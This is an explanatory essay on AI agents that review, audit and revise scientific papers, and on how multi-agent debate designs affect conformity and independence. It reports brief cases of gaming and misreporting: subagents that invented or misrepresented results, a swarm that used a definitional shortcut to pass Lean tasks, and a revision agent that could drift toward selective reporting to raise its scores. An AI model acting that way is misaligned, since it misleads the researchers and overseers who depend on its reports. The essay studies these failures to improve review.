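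AI reviewers can agree with human reviewers and still share a weakness with one another. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which studies whether a paper's language biases AI reviewers, compared scores for 504 ICLR papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were closer to the average human score than a typical human reviewer's were (0.882 against 0.835, where 1 is a perfect match). This measure also rewards cautious scoring, because a reviewer that gave every paper a middling score would often be close to the average. A model could do well on it and still give higher scores to papers written in a certain style.

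If several models favour the same feature of a text, such as a confident tone, a paper that misleads one of them is more likely to mislead the others. An author might exploit this, and adding more reviewers with the same weakness would offer little protection. Reviewers from different companies help only if they do not share it.

Authors can also make an AI review less informative without trying to mislead anyone. Goyal and colleagues recommend ScholarPeer to authors for feedback before submission, and Skepthical is open to the public. Suppose the authors in the invented example use the reviewer first and remove the 18 wrong findings it flags. If the conference then uses the same reviewer, the reviewer will probably miss most of the other 12 again, and its approval will add little to what the authors already knew.

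## Does critique by agents make scientific findings more reliable?

Finding an error in a paper doesn't by itself make the paper's findings more reliable. For a criticism to do that, several things have to happen:

1. The reviewer finds a real error.
2. The author believes the criticism.
3. The author's correction is right.
4. The revision doesn't introduce a new error.
5. The corrected claim survives an outside test, such as a rerun of the analysis or a new experiment.

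Without the outside test, nobody can be sure that the rest of the chain worked.

In the earlier invented example, 30 of 100 findings are wrong, and a reviewer flags 18 of the wrong ones and 10.5 of the right ones. Suppose authors act on 70% of the justified criticisms and 30% of the mistaken ones. Suppose also that their changes correct a wrong finding 80% of the time and always make a right one wrong. They then fix about 10 errors and create about 3, leaving about 23 wrong findings. The number of errors falls by only 23%, even though the reviewer found 60% of them. Authors who accepted every criticism would fix 14.4 errors and create 10.5, leaving about 26, so an author agent that gives in too easily gains less from the same reviewer.

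Most studies cover only the start of this chain. For example, Kim and colleagues had scientists rate whether criticisms of *Nature*-family papers were correct, but didn't measure whether anyone acted on them.

### Audits of existing work

Gusev and Bernal Neira list three audits in which agents checked research that people had done. In one, Inbar and Tannenbaum (2026) compared an agent's audit of 340 statistical claims with a human audit. The two agreed on 86% of the claims, and a third check of the disagreements found that both had made errors. If each verdict was simply right or wrong, exactly one auditor was wrong about each of the roughly 48 disputed claims, so the two error rates add up to at least 14%. The total is higher if both auditors were wrong about some of the same claims, because those count as agreement.

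Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a total of 111 computational physics papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a free program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. For each paper, a fresh agent read the text, planned its calculations, ran them within a limit of about two to four hours, and compared its results with the published ones. The agents matched 75.8% of 571 numerical claims to within 5%. They also raised substantive concerns about the methods of 47 papers (42%), although their instructions didn't ask for criticism.

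One of these papers reported that two energy levels in a single layer of tungsten disulphide were 571 millielectronvolts apart. The agent calculated 429. Its result for a similar material was within 2% of the paper's, and experiments on tungsten disulphide give 400 to 410, so the agent was probably right.

Of the 88 concerns, 85 came up only after an agent had run a calculation. Huang concludes that critique comes from reproducing a paper, not from reading it. But nobody had told these agents to look for flaws as they read, so the result is weak evidence of what a critical reader would find. In a second experiment, Huang asked an agent to criticise a paper, and it listed 14 concerns before using any tools, though it also had a working reproduction of the paper's results.

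An agent can also raise a concern when the paper has no error, because choosing different settings can give it a different result from the published one. Huang ran 12 of the papers on two separate machines, and the two runs had a type of substantive concern in common for only five of them.

The third audit, *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026), used 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. Four agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions, could read and run each project's code. On average, each agent made only 32% to 36% of the criticisms in the student reviews, which the course instructor had checked and combined.

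The agents often found code that ran without crashing but calculated the wrong thing. One disease model counted recoveries instead of new infections, and one project tested its model on simulated data rather than the real data. The students made 271 criticisms that none of the four agents made, and more than half of these concerned the argument or the interpretation of the results.

Checklists changed what the agents looked for but didn't clearly increase their overlap with the students. An agent with a checklist pointed out a missing comparison with a simpler model in about 13 of 16 projects from one semester. The agent without a checklist never pointed this out, but it was better at catching coding errors.

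Gusev and Bernal Neira write that the agents reliably caught technical problems. Lee and colleagues more cautiously call these problems "plausible technical errors". They verified some in individual case studies, but the agents' criticisms as a whole were not checked the way the instructor checked the students' criticisms.

These audits don't show whether agents improve on what people would do without them. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) randomly assigned 288 social scientists to 103 teams, which reproduced published results, looked for coding errors and proposed further checks. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than teams in which ChatGPT worked with little supervision, but no better than teams without AI. Newer models might change that result.

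### Do revised papers become truer, or only score higher?

In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a "scientist" agent revise 30 papers in response to reviews. The papers had been submitted to the ICLR conference, which rejected 25 and narrowly accepted the other five. For each revision, the agent changed the code, ran experiments and rewrote the paper while keeping its central idea. A reviewer agent then read the new manuscript, without seeing earlier versions or reviews, and its comments guided the next revision. In the main version of the experiment, the original human reviews guided the first of the five revisions.

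Vats's team also had the papers scored by Stanford Reviewer, an outside AI tool whose comments the scientist never saw.

| Scored by | Original | Best revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own reviewer | 5.37 | 6.53 | 1.16 |
| Stanford Reviewer | 5.50 | 6.15 | 0.65 |

Picking each paper's highest-scoring revision exaggerates the gain, because scores vary by chance from one review to the next. Vats and colleagues list every score their own reviewer gave to ten randomly chosen papers. The originals averaged 5.3, the highest-scoring revisions 6.6, and the final revisions 5.8, so the average gain was 1.3 points for the highest-scoring revisions but 0.5 for the final ones.

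Scores from the outside reviewer, Stanford Reviewer, rose a little over half as much as those from the system's own reviewer. Some of the changes may have suited only the system's reviewer, or the two may use their scales differently. Vats and colleagues take the outside scores as evidence that the papers improved. But Stanford Reviewer is also an AI system that judges the manuscript, so it could share the other reviewer's weaknesses. It also didn't score the comparison papers, which the scientist revised using only a fixed self-review prompt. The evidence that comments from the system's reviewer helped more than that prompt therefore comes from that reviewer's own scores.

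A paper's score could rise without its findings becoming more reliable. Suppose a reviewer objects that a result may hold on only one dataset. The scientist could test three more and report whatever it finds, or test ten and report only the three that worked. Either would answer the objection, and a reviewer that sees only the manuscript can't tell which the scientist did. A scientist that keeps making the kinds of changes that raised its score before may drift towards selective reporting without intending to deceive anyone.

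AppliedScientist has little protection against this. The prompt instructs the reviewer to leave code audits to other reviewers, but the loop has none. The scientist also sees the score of its previous revision. The reviewer would have had trouble noticing if the scientist had misreported something, though this doesn't show that it did.

The scientist resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how researchers had carried out or presented the work, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. The low rate for ideas is unsurprising because the scientist had instructions not to replace the central idea.

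In one case, revision probably did make a paper more accurate. The revised version of the paper, which is about hidden triggers that make an image model fail, points out that the trigger also covers part of the image, and calculates that this accounts for 30.4 percentage points of a 76.4% loss in image quality. Under the usual measure, the whole loss would have been attributed to the attack. But the revised version also reports a perfect score for a new method of detecting triggers, based on only 15 test cases. The reviewer noticed the small sample and still recommended acceptance.

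Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a similar gap between reviewers for ScientistTwo, a Google system that writes machine-learning papers. The system's own AI reviewer accepted 92% of the papers, while an AI reviewer that the developers had kept out of the system accepted 72%. Some of this gap could also be because the second reviewer is stricter.

Revisions can introduce errors too. *PaperAnchor* (2026) reports on 1,192 numbers that writing agents added or changed in 40 paper drafts. In a random sample of 300, 13 (about 4%) were wrong according to both of two audits. At that rate, drafts would gain slightly more than one wrong number each, on average. A reviewer that doesn't look at the code or data would probably miss most of them.

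An agent can also try to improve human reviews. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Review Feedback Agent, which gives reviewers feedback on their reviews. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira's survey, the feedback changed the reviews. Because the trial was randomised, this is good evidence that reviewers act on an agent's comments. It doesn't show that the papers became more reliable, because authors still had to make the right corrections in response, and a review can become clearer and more specific while its criticisms remain wrong.

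### Research that agents make and check themselves

Gusev and Bernal Neira, at Purdue University, gave swarms of agents a topic or a whole field and told them to keep making progress, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced 22 complete drafts and material for 23 more papers, in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. A fresh agent reviewed each result, and agents running on one company's models checked work by agents running on the other's.

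Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they had not finished, and they estimate that a full review would take one person more than seven months. A sample without errors is also weaker evidence about the rest than it may seem. If someone checked ten randomly chosen drafts and would have noticed any major error, finding none would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about a quarter of all drafts containing one.

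The agents did correct one serious mistake themselves. They had built software that calculates bounds on the solutions of optimisation problems, along with certificates that a separate program can check. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. In a later audit, agents found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps, so they repaired it and withdrew the claim. Only 188 of the old bounds passed the repaired check, although none turned out to be false. A new run certified 203.

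Before any person had looked at the work, agents had found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of. This shows that agents can find and correct errors without human help. The number of errors they miss is unknown, because nobody independently reviewed the same material.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did make such a comparison. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. Researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results as if for a conference. They scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

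The agents' own checks had caught many of the same faults as the human expert. One agent studied the personas that language models take on. The expert said the traits it used looked hand-picked, and in its final self-review the agent also called them hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case". The other agent looked for signals inside a model that would reveal when new data differ from what the model expects. After several failures, it concluded that no useful signal existed. The expert called this a "proof by example" fallacy, and the agent had also objected in its self-review that failing with six statistics didn't prove there was no such signal.

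The agents were weakest at correcting their work. They narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning their experiments, and they gave the most damaging criticisms about the same weight as minor ones. Their self-reviews never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision, but both papers were poor, so this doesn't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

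Even so, the checks probably made the papers more truthful, if not necessarily worth publishing. After a harsh self-review, the persona agent ran stronger experiments, including a comparison with a rival method that had the same training budget. The comparison overturned the paper's main claim. The lead agents also caught five cases in which subagents had invented or misrepresented results, and kept those results out of the final papers.

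These results are tentative because they rest on only two papers. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models might use criticism better. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research, Gusev and Bernal Neira list scores of 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 65% for GPT-6 Astra. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 22% on the same tasks, they saw many of the same failures.

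### Why a test differs from another opinion

A second model that reads the same manuscript is likely to overlook some of what the first one overlooked. Rerunning the analysis can catch errors that every reviewer misses, because the problems that can make a rerun go wrong, such as a missing file or a different software version, have little to do with what a reader would notice.

In the invented example, one reviewer left 59.5 right findings and 12 wrong ones unflagged, so 83% of the unflagged findings were right. Adding a second reviewer with the same blind spot didn't change that share. Suppose a rerun replaces the second review and passes 95% of right findings and 20% of wrong ones, whether or not they fall in the blind spot. Then 56.5 right findings and 2.4 wrong ones remain, and the share that is right rises to 96%.

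*PaperAnchor* allows a direct comparison between automatic recomputation and an auditing agent. A human checker recalculated 122 of the sampled numbers from the raw files and judged 13 wrong (not the same 13 that the two audits had agreed on). Recomputation had caught 11 of these and the agent 2. The comparison somewhat favours recomputation, because the checker looked at every correct number that recomputation had flagged but fewer than half of the correct ones it had passed. Recomputation also wrongly flagged 24 correct numbers.

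The human checker had accepted six of the numbers that both audits considered wrong, three of them because the checker trusted written entries in a results file. In an earlier audit, agents that could see how the recomputation had worked reported 40 errors, but a blind audit of the contested cases disagreed with 17 of those. Running a calculation is therefore less useful if the agent interpreting the result has already seen someone else's answer.

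A test can also show that a criticism is wrong. The paper in Huang's second experiment claimed that very small transistors made from single layers of arsenic or antimony could meet industry targets. The agent suspected that the paper's method underestimated the band gap, the energy electrons need before they can carry current, and expected that correcting the gap would make the transistors switch more sharply. The corrected gap was 68.7% larger, but the switching became slightly less sharp. In a written review, the agent's prediction might have seemed like sound criticism.

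Another of the agent's calculations did weaken the paper. The authors had assumed no electrical resistance at the contacts. The agent calculated that the smallest transistors would meet their target only if this resistance were about a quarter of the lowest that experimenters had achieved with such thin materials. This problem was not among the 21 concerns in the published peer reviews.

Mathematics has the strictest test. In the proof assistant Lean, researchers write a proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows. A proof that passes without unproved assumptions is valid whoever wrote it, but it may not prove what the paper claims. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a research swarm whose agents used a shortcut in a definition to pass 34 of 71 Lean tasks, and had not yet compared their own agents' Lean statements with the claims in the drafts. This comparison requires judgement,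 but it takes much less work than checking the whole proof.

Rerunning code shows whether the reported numbers follow from the data and the chosen analysis, but not whether the analysis was a good choice. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents produced 160 analyses of four research questions and reached opposite conclusions on each. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the analyses. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of them and also found analyses without major errors on both sides of each question. A favourable review or a successful rerun therefore wouldn't show which conclusion to believe. Comparing many reasonable analyses would at least show how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices.

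New experiments can reveal errors that rerunning an analysis on the original data can't. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that large replication projects reproduced only 36% of the published results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. If critique by agents removed mistakes from papers but no one collected new data, the papers could still report results that don't replicate.

The available tests vary by field. Mathematicians can use proof checkers such as Lean, and researchers in machine learning or computational physics can often rerun a study if its authors share enough detail. Formal proofs are also spreading into physical science, where researchers have used Lean to formalise theories of how gases bind to surfaces. Such a proof can't show that the theory's assumptions describe a real gas. Chemistry, biology and psychology often need new experiments, which take time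 and equipment that agents may not have. The Purdue agents proposed eight research programmes in catalysis, for example, but nobody has run the experiments.

Some questions, such as whether a result is important, have no such test in any field. Researchers can wait to see whether others use the result, or they can ask more reviewers, in which case they need to know how independently those reviewers formed their opinions.

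## Which arrangements keep agents' judgements independent?

Designers who want independent opinions can control what agents see of one another's work, or let agents see everything and try to make them harder to sway. Both approaches aim to reduce copying, but neither removes faults that agents share from the start. Many of these remedies protect wrong answers as well as right ones.

### Answering in private first

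If a program collects every agent's answer before showing any of them, no agent can copy another's, and a vote on those answers keeps whatever independence the agents had. But the agents can't learn from one another.

Hao and colleagues measured this drawback with five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 exam questions. The agents first answered separately. When they disagreed, they answered again, either after reconsidering alone or after reading what the others had written.

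| Procedure | Majority accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
| Five private answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Then reconsider alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Then read the others' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Then read answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Reconsidering alone did as well as the full exchange and used 36% fewer tokens. On the disputed questions, individual agents were more accurate after reading the others' reasoning (45.9%) than after reconsidering alone (42.2%). But the exchange corrected 107 majority verdicts and turned another 107 from right to wrong. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Convinced Whom?* that debate also produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than private reconsideration did. A group of different models might gain more from an exchange than five copies of one model.

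Answering privately before a discussion can also make an agent harder to sway, but apparently only if the agent can still see its answer. As Ni and Zou's experiment showed, hiding an earlier answer can make an agent much easier to sway. Three of their four models also gave in less often when they could see their earlier answer than when they had not answered beforehand (8% against 62% for Qwen3.5-4B), while Llama 3.1 8B gave in more often (90% against 60%). All of these first answers were right, and an agent might hold to a wrong one just as firmly.

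### Hiding counts and names

Hiding popularity counts stops agents from following them. Showing the counts but shuffling the list is less effective. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, for 12 of 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices still predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did.

A site could also delay showing the counts. Hashemi's team didn't test this, but the earlier queue of agents that are each right 70% of the time suggests how much it could help. With a running tally from the start, the queue ends in a correct cascade 75.3% of the time. If the tally stays hidden until nine agents have answered, the right answer leads by three or more votes 73.0% of the time, which starts a correct cascade at once. Some 5–4 splits also end in correct cascades later, adding 18.5 points for a total of about 91%. The gain would be much smaller if the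 nine agents shared a blind spot.

Removing names and other cues to who gave each answer can keep agents from deferring to particular peers or overrating themselves. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), this generally reduced switches from right to wrong answers more than switches from wrong to right ones. Removing such cues would also remove unsupported credentials such as "safety-audited agent", which had the largest effects in the study by Soffer and colleagues.

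But anonymity can hide good reasons to discount an answer, such as that three of the five answers came from copies of one model. A program can record which model gave each answer and show this to whoever counts the votes, but not to the agents.

### Resistance and receptivity

An agent that ignored its peers completely would never lose a right answer to them, but they could never correct it either. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, therefore measured two things:

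- *Resistance* is how often a model keeps an answer it got right alone when all its peers give the same wrong one.
- *Receptivity* is how often a model that was wrong alone switches to the right answer when all its peers give it.

The experiment used 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, and each model faced four scripted peers. The questions came from MMLU, from GPQA (difficult science questions) and from SimpleQA (factual questions without answer options). The less the models knew, the more they followed their peers. Without any remedy, resistance was 74.9% on MMLU, 41.1% on GPQA and 17.8% on SimpleQA, while receptivity was 59.6%, 70.0% and 94.3%, in the same order.

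Hussain and Nielbo then tried six remedies, two of them their own (the last two in the table). Each cell gives resistance, then receptivity.

| Remedy | What changes | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.9 / 59.6 | 41.1 / 70.0 |
| Devil's advocate | One peer gives a different wrong answer | 76.4 / 55.9 | 40.3 / 66.3 |
| Question distillation | "Focus only on the question itself" | 80.0 / 53.8 | 44.9 / 64.6 |
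| Confident persona | The model is "a confident, independent expert" | 79.4 / 50.1 | 49.1 / 59.2 |
| Reflection | Reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8 / 44.3 | 49.4 / 54.0 |
| Anchored reconsideration | Switch only for a specific reason | 79.8 / 48.9 | 45.7 / 58.8 |
| Reasoning first | Work through the question step by step | 77.5 / 61.8 | 45.8 / 60.0 |

On a plot of resistance against receptivity, the results for no remedy and the first five remedies fall close to a downward-sloping line, which Hussain and Nielbo call a frontier. The line accounts for 80% to 90% of the variation in resistance, depending on the dataset. The slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two datasets. Weng and colleagues, who introduced the persona and reflection prompts, had reported that both showed promise against conformity, but they measured only the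 benefit. On MMLU, reflection raises resistance by 7.9 points but lowers receptivity by 15.3.

Whether the reflection prompt improves accuracy depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and a unanimous group is right with probability q, whether or not the agent is. Reflection then adds 0.7 × 0.079 × (1 − q) to accuracy from cases where the agent is right and the group is wrong, and subtracts 0.3 × 0.153 × q from cases where the reverse is true. The two are equal when q is about 0.55. Unanimous groups are usually right more often than that, so the prompt would usually lower accuracy.

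Hussain and Nielbo wrote the anchored reconsideration prompt to escape the frontier, but it failed to do so. The peers in their test gave only an answer, so the prompt contained no specific reason for the model to find. Because right and wrong peers looked alike, an instruction could only make the model trust both more or both less. The result is therefore weak evidence about peers that offer something to check.

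Reasoning first was the exception because it raised both resistance (from 70.7% to 77.9%) and receptivity (from 62.9% to 72.5%) on the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as physics and formal logic. It made little difference on the 37 subjects that depend on recall. On GPQA it lowered receptivity by more than it raised resistance, probably because these models seldom reach the right answer there. Hussain and Nielbo sorted the subjects into the two groups after noticing the pattern, so the finding still needs a test on new questions, although a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 the same way. If the finding holds, stronger models should benefit on more subjects, because they can work out more answers.

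Two other studies also found that instructions alone don't help. Hao and colleagues gave a prompt that encouraged independence to the fifth of agents most likely to switch. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. But when the researchers used the answer key to pick out agents that had started out right, such a prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points in the group most at risk. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) promised agents a payoff for correct answers, which in many cases increased switches from right to wrong.

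### Assigning a dissenter

Hussain and Nielbo found that a dissenter weakens the pressure of a unanimous majority if the dissenter is right. Conformity on MMLU was 22.8% with four wrong peers and 15.3% when one of the four gave the right answer. A devil's advocate that gave another wrong answer had no clear effect on average, and lowered resistance in 14 of the 23 models. Three peers agreed on the wrong answer in both cases, so the dissenter's answer mattered more than its disagreement.

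An agent told to object will object whether or not it has found an error, so its objection isn't evidence of an error until someone checks the content. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people given the same role can argue superficially when they don't believe their own point.

The voting rule can also make a dissenter powerless. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents (a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert) that decides whether evidence supports a claim. The sceptic has a veto, but any two-agent majority decides the outcome before the veto can apply, so the sceptic can't stop the other two from accepting a claim.

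### Requiring evidence with each objection

Several recent designs have agents say exactly what is wrong with an answer. In *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026), an agent has to inspect a particular peer's answer, locate the error and explain how it affects the conclusion. *When Debate Helps* (2026) has agents write a short note on the one agreement or disagreement that matters most for correctness.

*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tells agents to redo the key steps before reading their peers' responses, and then to consider only objections that name a specific wrong step. But the peers' responses appear earlier in the same prompt, so they can already affect how an agent redoes those steps. To make the second attempt independent, a system would have to request it in a separate prompt without those responses.

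Agents can check a peer's reasons, but in Hussain and Nielbo's test they saw only bare answers. Reasons can also make wrong answers more convincing. Hao and colleagues chose 500 cases because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them, then had one peer present a wrong answer in four ways. The table shows how often models adopted that answer.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
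|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer, with a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer, with text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer, with plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Plausible wrong reasoning persuaded all three models most, though the messages also differed in length. Requiring specific objections will therefore do little good unless someone checks them. Qu and colleagues likewise recommend verifying peers' answers instead of just adding them up, and *TRACE* (2026) argues that something outside the dispute, such as a formal checker or a record of evidence, should settle it. Another language model reading the same text may share the debaters' faults.

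Agents could also learn when to yield by looking at their peers' past performance, which is evidence from outside the current exchange. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) is about building this kind of trust between agents. But a good record can also mislead agents, as it did in BenchForm's Trust protocol.

### Mixing models

Using different models is the only remedy here that directly addresses the faults models share, but the gain can be small, as it was for Kohli's panel of judges. *TRACE* advises treating agreement among models from different companies as weak evidence unless it comes with newly checked facts. Mixing models seems to work better when agents pool the problems they find than when they vote, because pooling keeps a problem that only one model found.

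### Limiting who sees whom, and CONCAT

Cutting links between agents slows the spread of mistakes, and the order in which agents speak also affects whether a group adopts one. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups adopted a misinformed agent's answer 0% to 17% of the time when that agent spoke first and 24% to 62% of the time when it spoke last. Having all agents answer at once removes the last speaker's advantage.

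CONCAT, a method by Ma and colleagues, combines private answers, fewer links and weighting by confidence:

1. Each agent answers alone. Its confidence is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote.
2. A program groups agents that gave the same answer and picks the most confident one in each group as its leader.
3. A formula predicts how much each leader would gain from reading each of the others, and the program cuts the least promising links.
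4. The leaders revise their answers, and a model reads all the agents' answers and writes the final one.

If four agents answer $418 and one answers $408, one agent from each side takes part in the discussion, so the agent that answered $408 doesn't face a majority. But if the four reached $418 independently, their agreement is good evidence, and the discussion ignores it. The model that writes the final answer still receives all five answers.

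When two leaders disagree completely, the main term of the formula is 4c(1 − c)s, where c is the reader's confidence and s is the other leader's confidence. This term equals s when the reader is 50% confident, but only 0.36s when the reader is 90% confident. A leader that is confidently wrong therefore has little chance of being corrected, although it needs correction most.

The table compares average accuracy and running time in seconds on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The plain vote takes the most common of several answers that one model writes separately.

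| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 62.7% (25 s) | 85.1% (30 s) | 87.0% (91 s) |
| Debate | 65.4% (94 s) | 85.3% (60 s) | 86.5% (170 s) |
| CONCAT | 65.0% (42 s) | 86.0% (30 s) | 85.8% (99 s) |

CONCAT was about as accurate as debate and took about half as long. Ma's team measure efficiency as accuracy divided by time, but don't report it for the plain vote. By that measure, the vote is more efficient than CONCAT on Llama (2.50 against 1.56) and on the largest Qwen model (0.95 against 0.87). Cutting links at random instead of by the formula lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on Qwen2.5 14B, so the formula seems to add little.

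### Separating criticism from scoring

A peer reviewer's score can influence a decision even when the written criticism doesn't support that score. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever criticises a paper should not also turn that criticism into a score. It also calls for an independent check of important judgements, a way to challenge them, and a lasting record of unsupported judgements that affected a decision.

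They tried this on one paper, which the ICLR 2025 conference had rejected with scores of 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. In one track, ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a critique without a score, and four people read the critique and then scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. In the other track, ChatGPT read the four original human reviews without their scores and inferred scores of 6, 8, 6 and 8. It also flagged problems in all four reviews, such as superficial or inaccurate comments. An experienced area chair considered both tracks and rejected the paper again.

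ChatGPT judged that the text of the review that had come with a 3 justified a 6, so the split can give an editor reason to ask what lay behind a lower score. But ChatGPT may be lenient. When it scored the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8 and found no faults in the critique. The study could not establish whether ChatGPT's flags were right.

The four human scores are close together, but they aren't independent. All four people had read the same critique, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and two never opened the paper. All four found the task easier than an ordinary review, and one thought it lowered the quality of the result. A conference that replaces separate readings with one shared critique saves work but loses some of the independence it needs.

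### One paper, reviewed twice

Suppose five agents review an invented study of a tutoring programme. The paper reports that 40 of 50 tutored pupils passed a test, compared with 30 of 50 untutored pupils. A footnote says 12 more pupils dropped out of the tutoring, and an appendix says the researchers assigned pupils to the groups at random.

In an open discussion, Agent 1 finds the result convincing but complains that the paper doesn't say how the researchers assigned the pupils. Agents 2 and 3 agree without opening the appendix. Agent 4 has noticed the footnote but doesn't mention it after seeing three reviews that treat the result as sound. Agent 5 recommends acceptance once the authors have explained the assignment. The editor receives a unanimous verdict that includes a false criticism and omits the serious problem Agent 4 noticed.

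With sealed reviews, the same agents follow these steps:

1. *Each agent submits its review before seeing any other.* It lists every problem with the relevant passage. This prevents copying, so Agent 4's point survives. Using different models may also reduce shared blind spots.
2. *A program merges the lists and removes the names and counts.* The complaint about assignment and the one about dropouts now look equally important, which protects the lone objection from the majority. The program keeps the names and counts for the editor.
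3. *A checker tests each disputed point*, meaning any point that some agents raised and others did not. It finds the explanation in the appendix and rejects the complaint about assignment. It then counts the 12 dropouts as failures, which lowers the tutored pass rate from 80% to 40/62, or 64.5%, and the lead over the other pupils from 20 points to 4.5. If all 12 would have passed, the rate would be 83.9%, so the programme may work, but the paper hasn't shown by how much. This step protects the verdict from both headcounts and persuasive writing.
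4. *The agents see the results and may revise their reviews.* This keeps them open to correction, but by evidence instead of by one another's opinions.
5. *Someone who wrote none of the criticisms scores the paper.* This stops a critic from giving a point more weight than the check supports. The editor also sees the original reviews and can tell which opinions came before any contact.

Checking each point works much better here than voting, because a vote would have dropped the problem that only Agent 4 noticed. Five lists also contain more false alarms than one, so the checker has more to do. It needs access to the data and the means to recalculate results, because a checker that only reads the paper and gives its view is just a sixth reviewer.

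Sealing the reviews can't reveal an error that every agent misses. An editor can catch some of these errors by having the checker rerun the main analysis even when no reviewer has questioned it.
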